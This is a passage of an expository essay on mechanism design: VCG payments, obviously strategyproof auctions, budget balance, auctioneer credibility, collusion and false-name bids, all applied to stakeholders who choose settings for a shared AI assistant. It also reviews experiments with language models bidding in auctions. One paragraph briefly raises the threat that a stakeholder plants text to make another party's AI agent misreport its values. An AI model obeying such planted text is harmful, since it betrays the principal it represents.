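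One reason is that misreporting often changes neither the outcome nor the payment, so people don't learn from experience. In the shared-assistant example, if the others are honest, the hospital gets B for 35 whatever value above 35 it reports for B. A person who reports 60 and sees a good result has no reason to change. A second reason is that people can see the advantage of honesty only by comparing their possible reports against every combination of reports the others might make. In a second-price auction, a higher bid seems to improve the chance of winning without raising the price. The bidder loses money by overbidding only when the second-highest bid lies between their value and their bid.

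VCG also has equilibria in which people report dishonestly and nobody can gain by changing their own report. Suppose the hospital reports 150 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, while the schools and the firms report 0 for everything. The operator chooses A, and nobody pays. The firms would have to pay 110 to get B or 150 to get C, so they can't gain by changing their report. Neither can the schools, and the hospital already has its favourite setting for free. But the true total for A is 60, compared with 90 for B. The hospital's lie would have cost it 75 if the others had reported honestly.

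In 2006, Cason and colleagues tested whether having multiple equilibria affects how often people report honestly. They compared two mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy: the pivotal mechanism, which has many equilibria, and a Groves mechanism with only one. Participants played the dominant strategy clearly more often when there was only one equilibrium.

### Making honesty obvious

Li proposed a stricter standard than strategyproofness. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Participants can then see that honesty is safe without considering every combination of reports the others might make.

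A sealed second-price auction fails this test, but an auction with a rising price passes it. The auctioneer raises the price in steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder dropped out. While the price is below a bidder's value, leaving gets them nothing, and staying until the price reaches their value can't leave them with less. Once the price is above their value, staying can only get them a loss or nothing.

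Both auctions give the item to the same person at the same price if everyone is honest, but people make smaller errors in the rising-price auction. Shah and colleagues estimate that the average error is 9.3 per cent of the average honest bid in the sealed auction, 5.8 per cent with a rising price, and 3.5 per cent if bidders can also see others drop out. They reconstructed these figures from published summaries rather than individual bids, so the ranking of the three formats is more reliable than the exact percentages. Part of the improvement may come from how the auction is explained, because people also bid more honestly when the experimenter describes a sealed auction as a rising price.

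Requiring a mechanism to be obviously strategyproof can lower the total value it guarantees. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) considers two bidders and two items, where a second item adds less value than the first. An obviously strategyproof mechanism can't guarantee more than half of the highest possible total value in this setting if it doesn't use chance, never pays bidders and never leaves an honest bidder worse off. VCG achieves the full total.

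A rising price also doesn't make honesty obvious when everyone shares the outcome. Suppose the operator asks the hospital whether it would pay 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, to have B instead of C. If the hospital stops early, at best the others support B strongly enough without it, and it gets B free. If it continues up to its true value of 40, at worst C wins anyway. The best result of stopping is better than the worst result of continuing. A bidder who drops out of an ordinary auction can't get the item free, because it goes to someone else.

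### Language models as bidders

A stakeholder could have an AI agent report for them, and the agent may be better at seeing why honesty is in the stakeholder's interest. Zhu and colleagues tested four older language models in auctions with three bidders, each with a value between $0 and $49. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
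| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

People usually bid too much in second-price auctions, but these models bid too little on average. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That would be sensible if winners paid their own bids. When a plan included a dollar amount, the bid was almost always close to it, so the errors came mainly from the choice of plan.

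Changing the instructions had large effects. On sealed bids, the average error in either direction was $3.20. It fell to $1.29 when the instructions explained what happens after winning or losing and that the bid doesn't set the price. A shorter reminder that "your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay" reduced it to $1.95. Both results are statistically significant on their own, but narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for all twenty wordings that Zhu and colleagues tried. Asking the models to think about what the other bidders would do made the bids worse.

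Telling a model to be risk-averse raised the average error to $4.71. A hospital might well give its agent that instruction, but this would be a mistake because honest bidding is best however much the bidder dislikes risk. The hospital might not notice the error by reading the agent's plans, since the two instructions that improved the bids hardly changed how often the plans stated the payment rule or explained why honesty was safe.

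Under the standard rules, the newer models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only three cents. When Zhu and colleagues described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. Many of its plans treated the auction as one in which winners pay their own bids, and correctly derived the best bid for that auction, which is two thirds of the value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, but the two GPT-5 models did not. A price list for each stakeholder is a similar way to explain VCG, so an operator who uses one should test it on the agents that will read it.

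Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared two smaller models in a sealed auction where the bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. In 30 runs with each model, the item always went to the bidder who valued it at 90. The winning bid was exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. They conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over to language models. Their data is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. If the runner-up bid its true value of 65, any winning bid from 75 to 100 gave the same result as 90. The inaccurate bids would matter if the runner-up valued the item at 85, because a bid of 75 could then lose.

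In all these auctions, the researchers told the model what the item was worth to it. An agent acting for a hospital would first have to find out what each setting of an assistant is worth to the hospital. That task is harder, and these experiments do not test it.

### The argument from changing prompts

A language model may rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that this defeats VCG. Suppose an agent prefers a to b under one prompt and b to a under another. Guo claims that, whatever the payments, some prompts make the agent better off reporting the preferences it would have under the other prompt.

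The payment formula in Guo's proof has the wrong sign, so it pays participants for the loss they cause others instead of charging them for it, as VCG does. In the shared-assistant example, firms that lied to get C would receive 50 instead of paying 50, and would end up with 115 instead of 20. Both people and language models would then gain by lying. With the correct sign, the usual proof applies. The prompt is already fixed when the agent reports, so the agent has one set of values, and no other report can give it a better result by those values than an honest one.

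The argument also treats the agent's preferences as the true ones. If the agent acts for a hospital, the hospital pays the charge and is affected by the outcome, so the true preferences are the hospital's. Changing the prompt can change the agent's report without changing what the settings are worth to the hospital. Under VCG, the hospital does best if the agent reports those values accurately, whatever the others report. Prompt changes can therefore introduce errors into the reports, and the hospital bears the consequences.

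For example, a prompt that stresses saving money might lead the agent to report 30 for B instead of 40. C would then win, and the hospital would end up with 0 instead of 5. In general, if no reported value is wrong by more than ε, the hospital loses at most 2ε compared with reporting accurately, so it has good reason to test its agent with several prompts before the vote. Guo's estimates suggest that reversals are uncommon, at 1.5 to 3.1 per cent for four older models in simple games.

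Two difficulties remain after this correction. The first is that one stakeholder might influence another's agent. Under VCG, the firms can't gain by changing their own report, but they may gain by changing the hospital's. If they planted text that made the hospital's agent report 0 for everything, they would get C for 10 instead of 50, and keep 55 instead of 20. The operator would need to protect the agents against such tampering, since no payment rule based on the reports can detect it.

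The second is that some principals may have no settled values either. If the hospital's managers would themselves give different numbers depending on how someone worded the question, there is no fixed standard for judging the agent's report. VCG would still remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would give the operator no way to choose among the answers.

### When others know something that matters

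VCG's guarantee doesn't cover *interdependent* values, where one participant's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. With an AI system, that information may be about safety.

Suppose the schools have tested setting B and know whether it leaks patient records. If it is safe, B is worth 40 to the hospital, as before. If it leaks, B is worth only 10, and nothing changes for the others. The total for B falls from 90 to 60, and C becomes the best setting with 85. If the operator asks only for values, the hospital may honestly report 40 for B even when B leaks and is worth only 10 to it.

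The operator could also ask the schools for their test result and use it to work out the hospital's value, but the usual VCG payments would then give the schools a reason to hide a leak. If they say that B is safe, the operator chooses B and charges them 5, leaving them with 25. If they report the leak, the operator chooses C and charges them nothing, leaving them with 20. By lying, they gain 5 and lower the true total from 85 to 60. Their report now affects the prices they face as well as the option chosen, because the operator uses it to calculate the hospital's loss.

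Other payments based on the reports can't solve the problem in general. Any payments that keep the schools honest must again give them a fixed price for each setting. B is worth 10 more than C to the schools whether or not it leaks. If B costs less than 10 extra, they will always report whatever gets them B, and if it costs more, whatever gets them C. At exactly 10, they would have no reason to lie, but the operator doesn't know the schools' values in advance. Their test result doesn't affect which setting they want to buy, so their choices can't reveal it.

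*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves a general version of this result. If each participant's private knowledge takes more than one number to describe, such as a value and a test result, a mechanism that always picks the best outcome usually cannot make honesty the best choice. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average when the others report honestly. The exceptions are cases in which values don't depend on other people's information and cases with a special symmetry that a slight change in the numbers would destroy. When a single number describes everything a participant knows, such a mechanism can make honesty the best choice under a further condition.

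In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) get around this result by having the operator choose the outcome from the reports, as before, but wait for further evidence before calculating what anyone owes. In the example, the hospital reports that B is worth 40 if it is safe and 10 if it leaks. The operator deploys the chosen setting, observes whether it leaks, and uses the hospital's value for that case to calculate the schools' charge.

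| Schools' test result | Schools' report | Setting | Charge after the evidence | Left for the schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B | 5 | 25 |
| Safe | Leaks | C | 0 | 20 |
| Leaks | Leaks | C | 0 | 20 |
| Leaks | Safe | B | 35 | −5 |

If the schools hide a leak, they now have to pay for the harm it does to the hospital. Honesty is best for them in both cases, as long as the others are honest too. This is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, but it holds even if the schools learn what everyone else knows before they report.

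The guarantee is exact if the evidence fully reveals the truth, or if the evidence is right on average and values change in proportion to the quantity the operator measures. For example, the operator might use a random sample to estimate the share of conversations that leak records. Sampling errors would cancel out on average if the hospital's loss were proportional to that share, but not if the hospital could tolerate a few leaks and had to close after many. In that case, honesty is only approximately best, and the approximation improves as the operator collects more data.

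Bergemann and colleagues apply their method to language models that several content providers want to influence. The providers report what they want from the model and what they know about its users. The operator then chooses the distribution over responses using the same kind of objective as Sun and colleagues. After users see the responses, the operator can calculate the payments from their clicks on links, follow-up questions and time spent.

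This works best for information that the operator can check soon. Clicks arrive within minutes, but a security flaw may stay hidden for years, and a rare disaster may not happen before the payments are due. Clicks also measure interest, not harm. If the operator can't observe the harm, the schools can again hide what they know. Even if the operator discovers the harm later, it must still be able to collect 35 from the schools, so it might need to hold a deposit.

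### Paying raters for careful work

Raters with no stake in the outcome have no reason to exaggerate, but they may answer at random to save time. A VCG charge doesn't help with this, because raters who report no preference pay nothing and avoid reading the responses.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who decide both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. They propose a family of payment schemes, Acyclic Peer Agreement, and set out three properties that a good scheme should have. One is that there should be no equilibrium in which raters answer without informing themselves. They hope to prove that their schemes have all three.

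Schemes like this reward raters for agreeing with one another, on the assumption that people who read the same two responses carefully will tend to reach the same judgement. That is plausible when raters are judging which of two summaries is more accurate, but much less so when the hospital and the firms are comparing a cautious answer with a permissive one, because they can both read carefully and still disagree. A simple reward for agreement would then encourage whichever side expected to be outnumbered to report the other side's preference.

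## Where the collected money goes

In the shared-assistant example, the hospital pays 35, the schools pay 5 and the firms pay nothing, so the operator collects 40 (in thousands of dollars). Setting B is worth 90 to the three stakeholders together, so if the operator destroyed the money, they would be left with 50. They would do better as a group if the operator charged nothing and picked a setting at random, since even A, the worst of the three settings, has a total value of 60.

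Most ways of handing the money back to stakeholders give them a reason to lie again. If each stakeholder gets back whatever they paid, nobody pays anything, and the firms can again gain 45 by overstating the value of C. Suppose the operator instead divides the 40 in proportion to what each stakeholder reported for B. The firms get 20/90 of it, or about 9. If they add 100 to their reports for all three settings, the outcome and the payments stay the same, but the firms now get 120/190 of the 40, or about 25.

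Equal shares are harder to exploit, but they aren't safe. If the firms report 69 for C instead of 65, B still wins, but the hospital pays 39 and the schools 9, so the firms' third of the total rises from 13.3 to 16. Ephrati and Rosenschein showed the same problem in an example with toy blocks. Tideman and Tullock concluded that the money must be wasted or given to people who don't vote.

### Why the payments can't add up to zero

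A refund leaves incentives alone only if the person who receives it can't affect it. In the Groves formula, p = h − W(x), any such refund is part of h. So the operator's only freedom is to choose a better h for each stakeholder. Mingyu Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, derives a simple expression for the total collected, which has this general form for n participants:

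p₁ + … + pₙ = h₁ + … + hₙ − (n − 1)S.

Here S is the highest reported total. It appears n − 1 times because each person's reported value counts in the payments of the other n − 1 people. For the payments to cancel out, the h terms must add up to (n − 1)S for every possible set of reports.

In 1979 Green and Laffont proved that, in general, no mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total, make honesty a dominant strategy and have payments that add up to exactly zero. A case with two participants shows why. Suppose the hospital and the firms choose between B and C, and C is worth nothing to the hospital. The table gives the highest total, S, for four combinations of reports.

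| | Firms value B at 20, C at 65 | Firms value both at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital values B at 40 | 65 | 60 |
| Hospital values B at 0 | 65 | 20 |

Each side's h depends only on the other side's report. When the hospital's value for B rises from 0 to 40, only the firms' h can change, and it must change by the same amount in both columns. But S stays the same in the first column and rises by 40 in the second, so the two h terms can't always add up to S.

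With the schools as a third participant, each h can depend on two reports, so the hospital's change can have different effects in the two columns. The gap between those effects must be the same whatever the schools report. The gap is 40 if the schools value both settings at zero. But if they value B at 100 and C at zero, B wins in all four cases, the hospital's change adds 40 in both columns, and the gap is 0. The proof adds another comparison of this kind for each additional participant.

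### Refunds that ignore the recipient's report

An operator can still return part of the money. Bailey (1997), in *The Demand Revealing Process*, proposed applying the "without you" idea a second time, by refunding each participant the amount the operator would have collected in their absence, divided by the number of participants. The operator would collect 10 without the hospital, 50 without the schools and 10 without the firms. The refunds are therefore 3.3, 16.7 and 3.3, which leaves the operator with 16.7 of the 40 it collected.

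Bailey's errors average out to zero and shrink quickly as the group grows, but in a single case the operator may owe more in refunds than it collects. If B were worth 70 to the schools instead of 30, the operator would collect 5 and owe refunds of 35.

Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), rules out such deficits. The refund to participant i is

rᵢ = Rᵢ/n,

where Rᵢ is the least that the operator could have collected, given the others' reports, over every report that i might have made. Each Rᵢ is at most the amount actually collected, so the refunds can't exceed it. In Cavallo's example, four bidders value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8, and the refunds are 1.25, 1.25, 2 and 2, which returns 81 per cent of the money.

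For a single item and n bidders, Cavallo's rule always returns at least (n − 2)/n of the revenue, or 80 per cent with ten bidders. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) credits Guo and Conitzer, and independently Hervé Moulin, with the rule with the best worst case when the items are identical. For one item, that rule guarantees a share of 1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), or 98 per cent with ten bidders.

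These guarantees don't carry over to a shared assistant. Two bidders who both want an item are bound to conflict, but a stakeholder might agree with everyone else. If the hospital had reported 65 for C and nothing for A and B, C would have won no matter which single stakeholder was removed, so nobody would have paid anything. The schools could have done the same by reporting 65 for C alone, and the firms by reporting 40 for B alone. Every Rᵢ is therefore zero, and so is every refund. Cavallo proves that when people may report any values, no mechanism can return anything if it always picks the highest total, keeps honesty dominant, never runs a deficit and never leaves an honest participant worse off. Limiting the values people may report may not help much, since the refunds here are zero even though none of these reports exceeds 65.

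Giving up the last of those conditions allows larger refunds, because the operator can then charge people who aren't pivotal. Mingyu Guo studies a group deciding whether to build something that costs 1 and is worth between 0 and 1 to each member. The ideal h would include most of the shortfall, the amount by which the reported total falls below the cost. But the shortfall depends on the member's own report, which h must ignore. The operator therefore estimates it by replacing that report with reports drawn from the other members and averaging the results. It estimates the error in this estimate the same way, then the error in that correction, and so on. Finally, it adds a surcharge to prevent a deficit.

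The share of total value lost in the worst case approaches zero as the group grows, which settles a question open since 2012, but it shrinks only as 1/log log n. With a million members, the method would use about ten rounds of correction, and the bounds in the proof would still allow a loss of roughly 70 per cent. An older mechanism by Guo guarantees a loss of at most half.

### Giving the money to someone without a vote

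An operator can balance the budget exactly by ignoring one stakeholder's report and giving that stakeholder the money collected from the others. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) calls this participant the *sink*. The others take part in an ordinary VCG mechanism, as though the sink didn't exist. The next table shows the result for each possible sink in the shared-assistant example, including payments and receipts.

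| Sink | Setting | Money passed on | Hospital keeps | Schools keep | Firms keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 85 |
| Schools | C | 50 | 0 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Firms | B | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 90 |

All three totals are far above the 50 that remains if the operator destroys the money. The drawback is that the sink has no influence on the choice. As the sink, the hospital would get a permissive assistant and 10 in compensation, although B is worth 40 to it.

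Nath and Sandholm prove that any rule that doesn't use chance, treats all outcomes alike, makes honesty a dominant strategy and pays out exactly what it collects must have a sink, a participant whose preferences it ignores. This holds even if values are limited to a known range. The result strengthens Green and Laffont's theorem, since a rule that ignores somebody can't always choose the outcome with the highest total value. In the worst case, the loss equals the full width of one participant's range of values. That would be a tiny share of the total for a group of a thousand, but for three organisations it could be most of what is at stake.

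The operator could draw the sink at random. Nath and Sandholm tested this on ratings of films and jokes, with groups of 10 to 210 people, and found that average losses were 5 to almost 100 times smaller than the worst-case bound. Using the reports to choose the sink is riskier. In one of their examples, the operator looks for a participant who couldn't have changed the outcome, and another participant gains by submitting a false report that leaves no one who meets that condition.

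The money can also go to an outsider, which lets every stakeholder keep a vote. Tideman and Tullock suggest that two communities could swap their surpluses. The operators of two separate assistants could do the same, as long as no stakeholder takes part in both. The participants must also not care whether the outsider gets more money. If the money went to a children's charity that the schools cared about, the schools would have a reason to push up the hospital's bill.

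### Balancing the budget with weaker promises

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, found in 1979 that payments can balance exactly if honesty only has to be best on average. Their *expected-externality mechanism* pays each participant for the effect that their report can be expected to have on the others, instead of the effect that it turns out to have. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, gives the amount that participant i receives as

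tᵢ = Gᵢ − (sum of everyone else's G)/(n − 1).

Person i receives Gᵢ, the expected change in the others' total value that results from i's report, assuming the others are honest. Everyone else pays for it in equal shares, so the transfers always add up to zero. Receiving Gᵢ leads i to take the others' interests into account, and the amount i pays toward the others' transfers doesn't depend on i's report.

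In Csóka's example, three people decide on a change that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to each of them. They adopt it if at least two gain. Before anyone reports, any two of them can expect 6 in total. That rises to 7 if the third person reports a gain and falls to 5 if that person reports a loss, so G is 1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. If one person reports a loss and two report gains, the loser pays 2, and each gainer receives 1. The change goes ahead, and the loser ends up with −8.

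Before learning their own values, all three expect to gain 3 by joining. But someone who already knows the change would hurt them expects to lose 2.5, and would stay out if that let them avoid the change.

The formula also relies on everybody's beliefs being right. Suppose the formula assumes even odds, but each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of favouring the change. An honest opponent then has little chance of stopping it and still has a G of −1. By reporting a gain, the opponent raises the chance of adoption only from 81 to 99 per cent and receives 2 more, so it comes out about 0.9 ahead. The hospital, the schools and the firms would need to agree on these probabilities before reporting, and the operator would need to know them.

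Csóka describes a newer balanced mechanism that takes the reports one at a time. If a report improves another participant's expected outcome, that participant pays the reporter for the improvement. If the report worsens it, the reporter compensates that participant. In the example, every honest participant can expect 3 before learning their own value, whatever the others report. The mechanism still needs the right probabilities, and a person who knows that the change would hurt them may expect a loss.

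A different proposal, from Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, relies on people's caution. The operator publishes several balanced payment rules and picks one after the reports arrive, by a procedure that ignores the reports and has no known odds. Applied to the shared assistant, it could use these two:

| Rule | Hospital pays | Schools pay | Firms pay |
|---|---|---|---|
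| First | 35 | −15 | −20 |
| Second | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Each stakeholder's worst case is the usual VCG payment, so people who judge a mechanism only by its worst case have the usual reason to report honestly. The method fails for people who assign probabilities to the rules. If the firms expect a fair coin toss, their average refund is 10, and they can raise it to 12 by reporting 69 for C. Odahara shows that if everyone knows the exact probabilities and every rule has some chance of being used, the method can balance only payments that already balanced without it.

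### Transfers that remove dishonest equilibria

Operators can also use transfers to deal with dishonest equilibria. In one such equilibrium under VCG, the hospital gets A by exaggerating while the others report zero for everything. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that transfers can make honest reporting the only equilibrium in mechanisms where honest reporting is strictly best on average.

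The method adds bets between participants. Suppose the hospital and the firms each choose between a high and a low report, and honest participants would each report high half the time. The hospital wins a bet against the firms if their reports match and loses if they differ. If the firms are honest, the hospital's expected winnings are zero whatever it reports, so the bet doesn't change its incentive to be honest. But if the firms report high more often than they should, the hospital profits by reporting high, and the firms then do better by switching to low. With the bets alone, no pattern of reports is stable unless both sides report high half the time. If the bets are large enough, they outweigh the incentives that sustained a dishonest equilibrium.

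Whitmeyer's proof assumes that the operator knows the probability of every set of values, that the participants' values are independent and that payments can be as large as necessary. It also scales the two sides of the bets differently, so the operator may have to cover a shortfall. A hospital would probably rather risk a bad equilibrium than stake millions on a bet about the firms' reports.

### When participants can refuse

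The budget problem gets worse if each participant can insist on keeping things as they are. Suppose the hospital's contract entitles it to B, the firms want C, and the schools don't care. B is worth 40 more than C to the hospital, and C is worth 45 more than B to the firms, so switching to C would create a gain of 5. VCG keeps the firms honest by charging them the hospital's loss of 40, and keeps the hospital honest about that loss by paying it the firms' gain of 45. Each side ends up 5 better off, but the operator collects 40 and pays out 45, so it has to provide the missing 5.

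Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem extends beyond VCG. When a buyer and a seller have independent private values whose ranges overlap, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade, make honesty best on average, let either side refuse and avoid outside money all at once. Cavallo describes this as extending an earlier result by Leonid Hurwicz for dominant strategies. The expected-externality mechanism avoids the conflict only because people must commit to it before they know their own values.

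In 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that large groups can do even worse. Suppose 1,000 clinics are considering an upgrade that costs 4 per clinic and is worth between 0 and 10 to each, with an average of 5. The total value is almost certain to be near 5,000, well above the cost of 4,000. But no clinic's report is likely to affect the decision, so VCG collects nothing, and other mechanisms can't collect much more. A clinic that values the upgrade at nothing will refuse to pay, and every other clinic can claim to value it at nothing too, with almost no risk of losing the upgrade. If each clinic can refuse to pay and no outside money is available, the chance that the upgrade goes ahead falls toward zero as the group grows.

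An operator could charge every clinic 4 and go ahead with the upgrade, but clinics that value it at less than 4 would be worse off. The operator has more options if it can exclude clinics that don't pay, as the seller of an AI assistant usually can. A clinic that refuses to pay then loses the assistant, so it can't expect to get the upgrade for free.

### Large groups collect less money

In large groups, the surplus often disappears. Suppose there were ten hospitals, ten groups of schools and ten groups of firms, with the same values as before. B would beat C by 900 to 850. No single participant could change that result, so nobody would pay.

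Tideman and Tullock estimated that when people vote on how much of something to buy, the charges total about one voter's share of the cost. For the US federal budget of the 1970s, that was around $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. They argued that an operator could waste such sums, which are smaller than the cost of running the vote. The operator could also share the money equally, since with more than about a hundred voters the effect on incentives would be tiny. Some versions of quadratic voting also share out the revenue.

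The incentive to report carefully shrinks along with the charges. A voter whose report almost never changes the outcome has little to gain from working out what each option is worth. With thousands of labelers, an operator would have hardly any surplus left over, but the payments would do little to improve the labels.

A few large organisations, by contrast, have good reason to think about their reports, but the charges can take 40 of a total value of 90. *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, which Groves and John Ledyard published in 1977, objects to this waste and warns that the charges can bankrupt some participants.

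### The developer as recipient

The company that runs the assistant is the most convenient outsider to receive the money. It reports no preferences, so paying it doesn't change the stakeholders' reasons to be honest. No money is wasted, since the stakeholders keep 50 and the company gets 40. The company could even return the money in advance by lowering its subscription fee by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on anyone's report.

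But the developer earns money only when stakeholders disagree, and it designs the settings they disagree about. If it lowered B's value to the schools from 30 to 26, B would still beat C by 86 to 85. The hospital's payment would rise from 35 to 39, so the developer would earn 4 more by making the schools worse off. It could also raise C's value to the firms from 65 to 69. B would still win, so nobody would use the improved setting, but the developer would collect 48 instead of 40. If it dropped C from the list, it would collect nothing. A developer could do any of this while following the payment rules.

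The developer could earn still more by breaking the rules. The hospital sees its own report, the chosen setting and its bill, but the bill depends on what the others would have had without the hospital. If the reports are private, the developer can claim that C would have beaten B by almost 40 in the hospital's absence, and charge it almost 40. It can also tell the schools and the firms separately that A would have beaten B by almost 20 without them, and charge each group almost 20. Each claim is consistent with what that stakeholder can see. The developer would collect almost 80 instead of 40, and no stakeholder could detect the fraud alone.

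Akbarpour and Li (2020) study this temptation in *Credible Auctions*, where they call a mechanism *credible* if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking its rules in a way that no bidder could detect alone. A second-price auction isn't credible, because a bidder who offers $100 and is billed $99 can't tell whether anyone bid $99. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail-in bids, even when the second-highest bids were much lower. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the US Justice Department's 2023 antitrust case against Google in effect accuses the company of manipulating its advertising auctions from a similar position.

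Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that maximizes average revenue can be sealed, strategyproof and credible at once. The auctioneer has to choose between a sealed auction in which winners pay their own bids and an auction with a rising price. The first gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In the second, an auctioneer who invents bids risks losing the last real bidder.

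Their theorem covers the sale of a single item when only winners pay, but the reason behind it also applies to a shared assistant. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, each person's bill must depend on the others' reports, and if only the developer sees those reports, it can misstate them.

The stakeholders could prevent false bills by announcing their reports publicly and at the same time, so that everyone could check the arithmetic. But the hospital would then have to reveal to its suppliers and competitors how much it values each setting. Publication also wouldn't stop the developer from inventing a participant. A fictitious firm that reported 4 for C would raise the total collected from 40 to 48. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of cheating, since the real participants may see every report correctly and still not know which are fake.

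Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the auctioneer. In a *deferred revelation auction*, bidders commit to encrypted bids and reveal them later, so the auctioneer can't invent a bid after seeing the others. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that this approach also works for some sales of several items, if bidders' values are distributed in certain ways, but that the guarantee fails for more complicated sales. None of these results covers a single decision that everyone shares.

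A bill is hardest to check when the outcome is a trained model. Even if all the reports are public, the hospital can verify its bill only by training the model the others would have had without it. The developer can raise the bill by using more computing power on that model than on the one it deploys, because the resulting difference in quality looks like harm the hospital caused. Sending the money to an unconnected body would remove the developer's motive to inflate the bill. However, the developer might still prefer the setting that brings it the most customers, and it would still add up the reports.

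## Collusion and fake identities

VCG payments make honesty the best choice for a participant who acts alone and controls only one report. Two participants who coordinate their reports can do better by lying, and so can one participant who registers under two names.

Suppose the hospital and the schools each add 50 (in thousands of dollars) to the value they report for B. B then wins 190 to 85. It would still win 100 to 85 without the hospital and 110 to 65 without the schools, so neither is pivotal. They get the same setting as before, but their joint bill falls from 40 to 0.

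The firms can use a fake identity to change the outcome. If they register as two participants who each report 100 for C and nothing for A and B, C wins by 220 to 70. C would still win by 120 to 70 if either one were removed, so neither pays. If the firms had won C with a single false report instead, they would have paid 50.

### One interest with several reports

Suppose one interest controls two reports and wants setting x. Let W(y) be the total that everyone else reports for setting y. Neither report costs anything if x would still win without it, which means that the other report r must satisfy

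r(x) + W(x) ≥ r(y) + W(y)

for every other setting y. Each report alone must therefore be enough to carry the outcome.

The firms value C 45 more than B, so to avoid paying, the hospital and the schools must each claim that B is worth at least 45 more to them than C. The true differences are 40 and 10, which is why both pay when they are honest. The two fake firms need only report 50 each for C, because the hospital and the schools together value B 50 more than C. A report of 50 is less than C is really worth to the firms, so neither report has to look suspicious. With more than two reports, the outcome must stay the same if any one of them is removed. Eleven identities could therefore each report as little as 5 for C, since any ten of them would still total 50.

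The proof that honesty is best doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that participants can't change h in their own payment, p = h − W(x). But h depends on the other reports, and here the same interest controls a participant's report and one of the others. When the schools add 50 to their value for B, the hospital's h rises from 85 to 100 and the others' total for B rises from 50 to 100, so the hospital's payment falls from 35 to 0. Collusion and fake identities are the same problem for the operator, which calculates every charge as if each report came from a separate interest.

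Groups that train a language model together can exploit this too. The payments that Sun and colleagues propose give a group a reason to report its size honestly, but not to register only once. In the earlier example of a clinic and a bank, the clinic ended up with 0.59 when it reported honestly. If it claims ten members and a reward of 0 for permissive responses, the model almost always gives the cautious response, which is worth 1 to the clinic, but the clinic pays 1.06 and ends up worse off. If it registers as two groups of five members instead, the model is the same but the two charges total less than 0.001, so the clinic ends up with almost 1.

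### False names in auctions

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, study bidders who can open several email accounts. In one of their examples, one bidder values each of two items at 7, while a rival values the pair at 12 and either item alone at nothing. The first bidder wins both items and pays 12 when bidding under one name, but pays 10 in total, 5 per name, when using a separate name to bid 7 for each item.

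No combinatorial auction can always reach the highest total value and also make honest bidding under a single name a dominant strategy. The proof assumes that bidders care only about the items they win and can't impersonate another real bidder, and that the auctioneer doesn't know how many names each bidder has.

VCG does resist false names in some auctions. Let T be the highest total that the operator can reach with a given set of reports. A participant who submits reports 1 and 2 separately, instead of adding them together in one report, saves

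[T(1, 2, others) − T(1, others)] − [T(2, others) − T(others)].

Splitting a report therefore saves money only if report 2 adds more to the total when report 1 is present than when it is absent. Yokoo and colleagues show that this can't happen when the items are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Bidders then compete for the same units. In a shared decision, reports for the same setting reinforce each other. The second fake firm adds 100 to the total if the first is present and 50 if it isn't, so the firms save 50.

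Yokoo and colleagues describe false names as a very restricted kind of collusion, but protection against one doesn't guarantee protection against the other. Suppose a seller fixes a price and draws the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. No group can gain by misreporting its members' values, but one person can improve their chances by entering under several names. In another of their examples, two bidders each prefer a different item, and VCG charges each of them 8 because the other bidder wants that item too. False names can't help either bidder, but both pay nothing if each hides their interest in the other's item.

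### Coalitions and bribes

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, study a group's decision on whether to go ahead with a single project. Suppose a mechanism always makes the choice with the highest total value and makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals. They prove that it can't also make honesty a dominant strategy for coalitions, even if the operator cares only about coalitions of one size, such as five.

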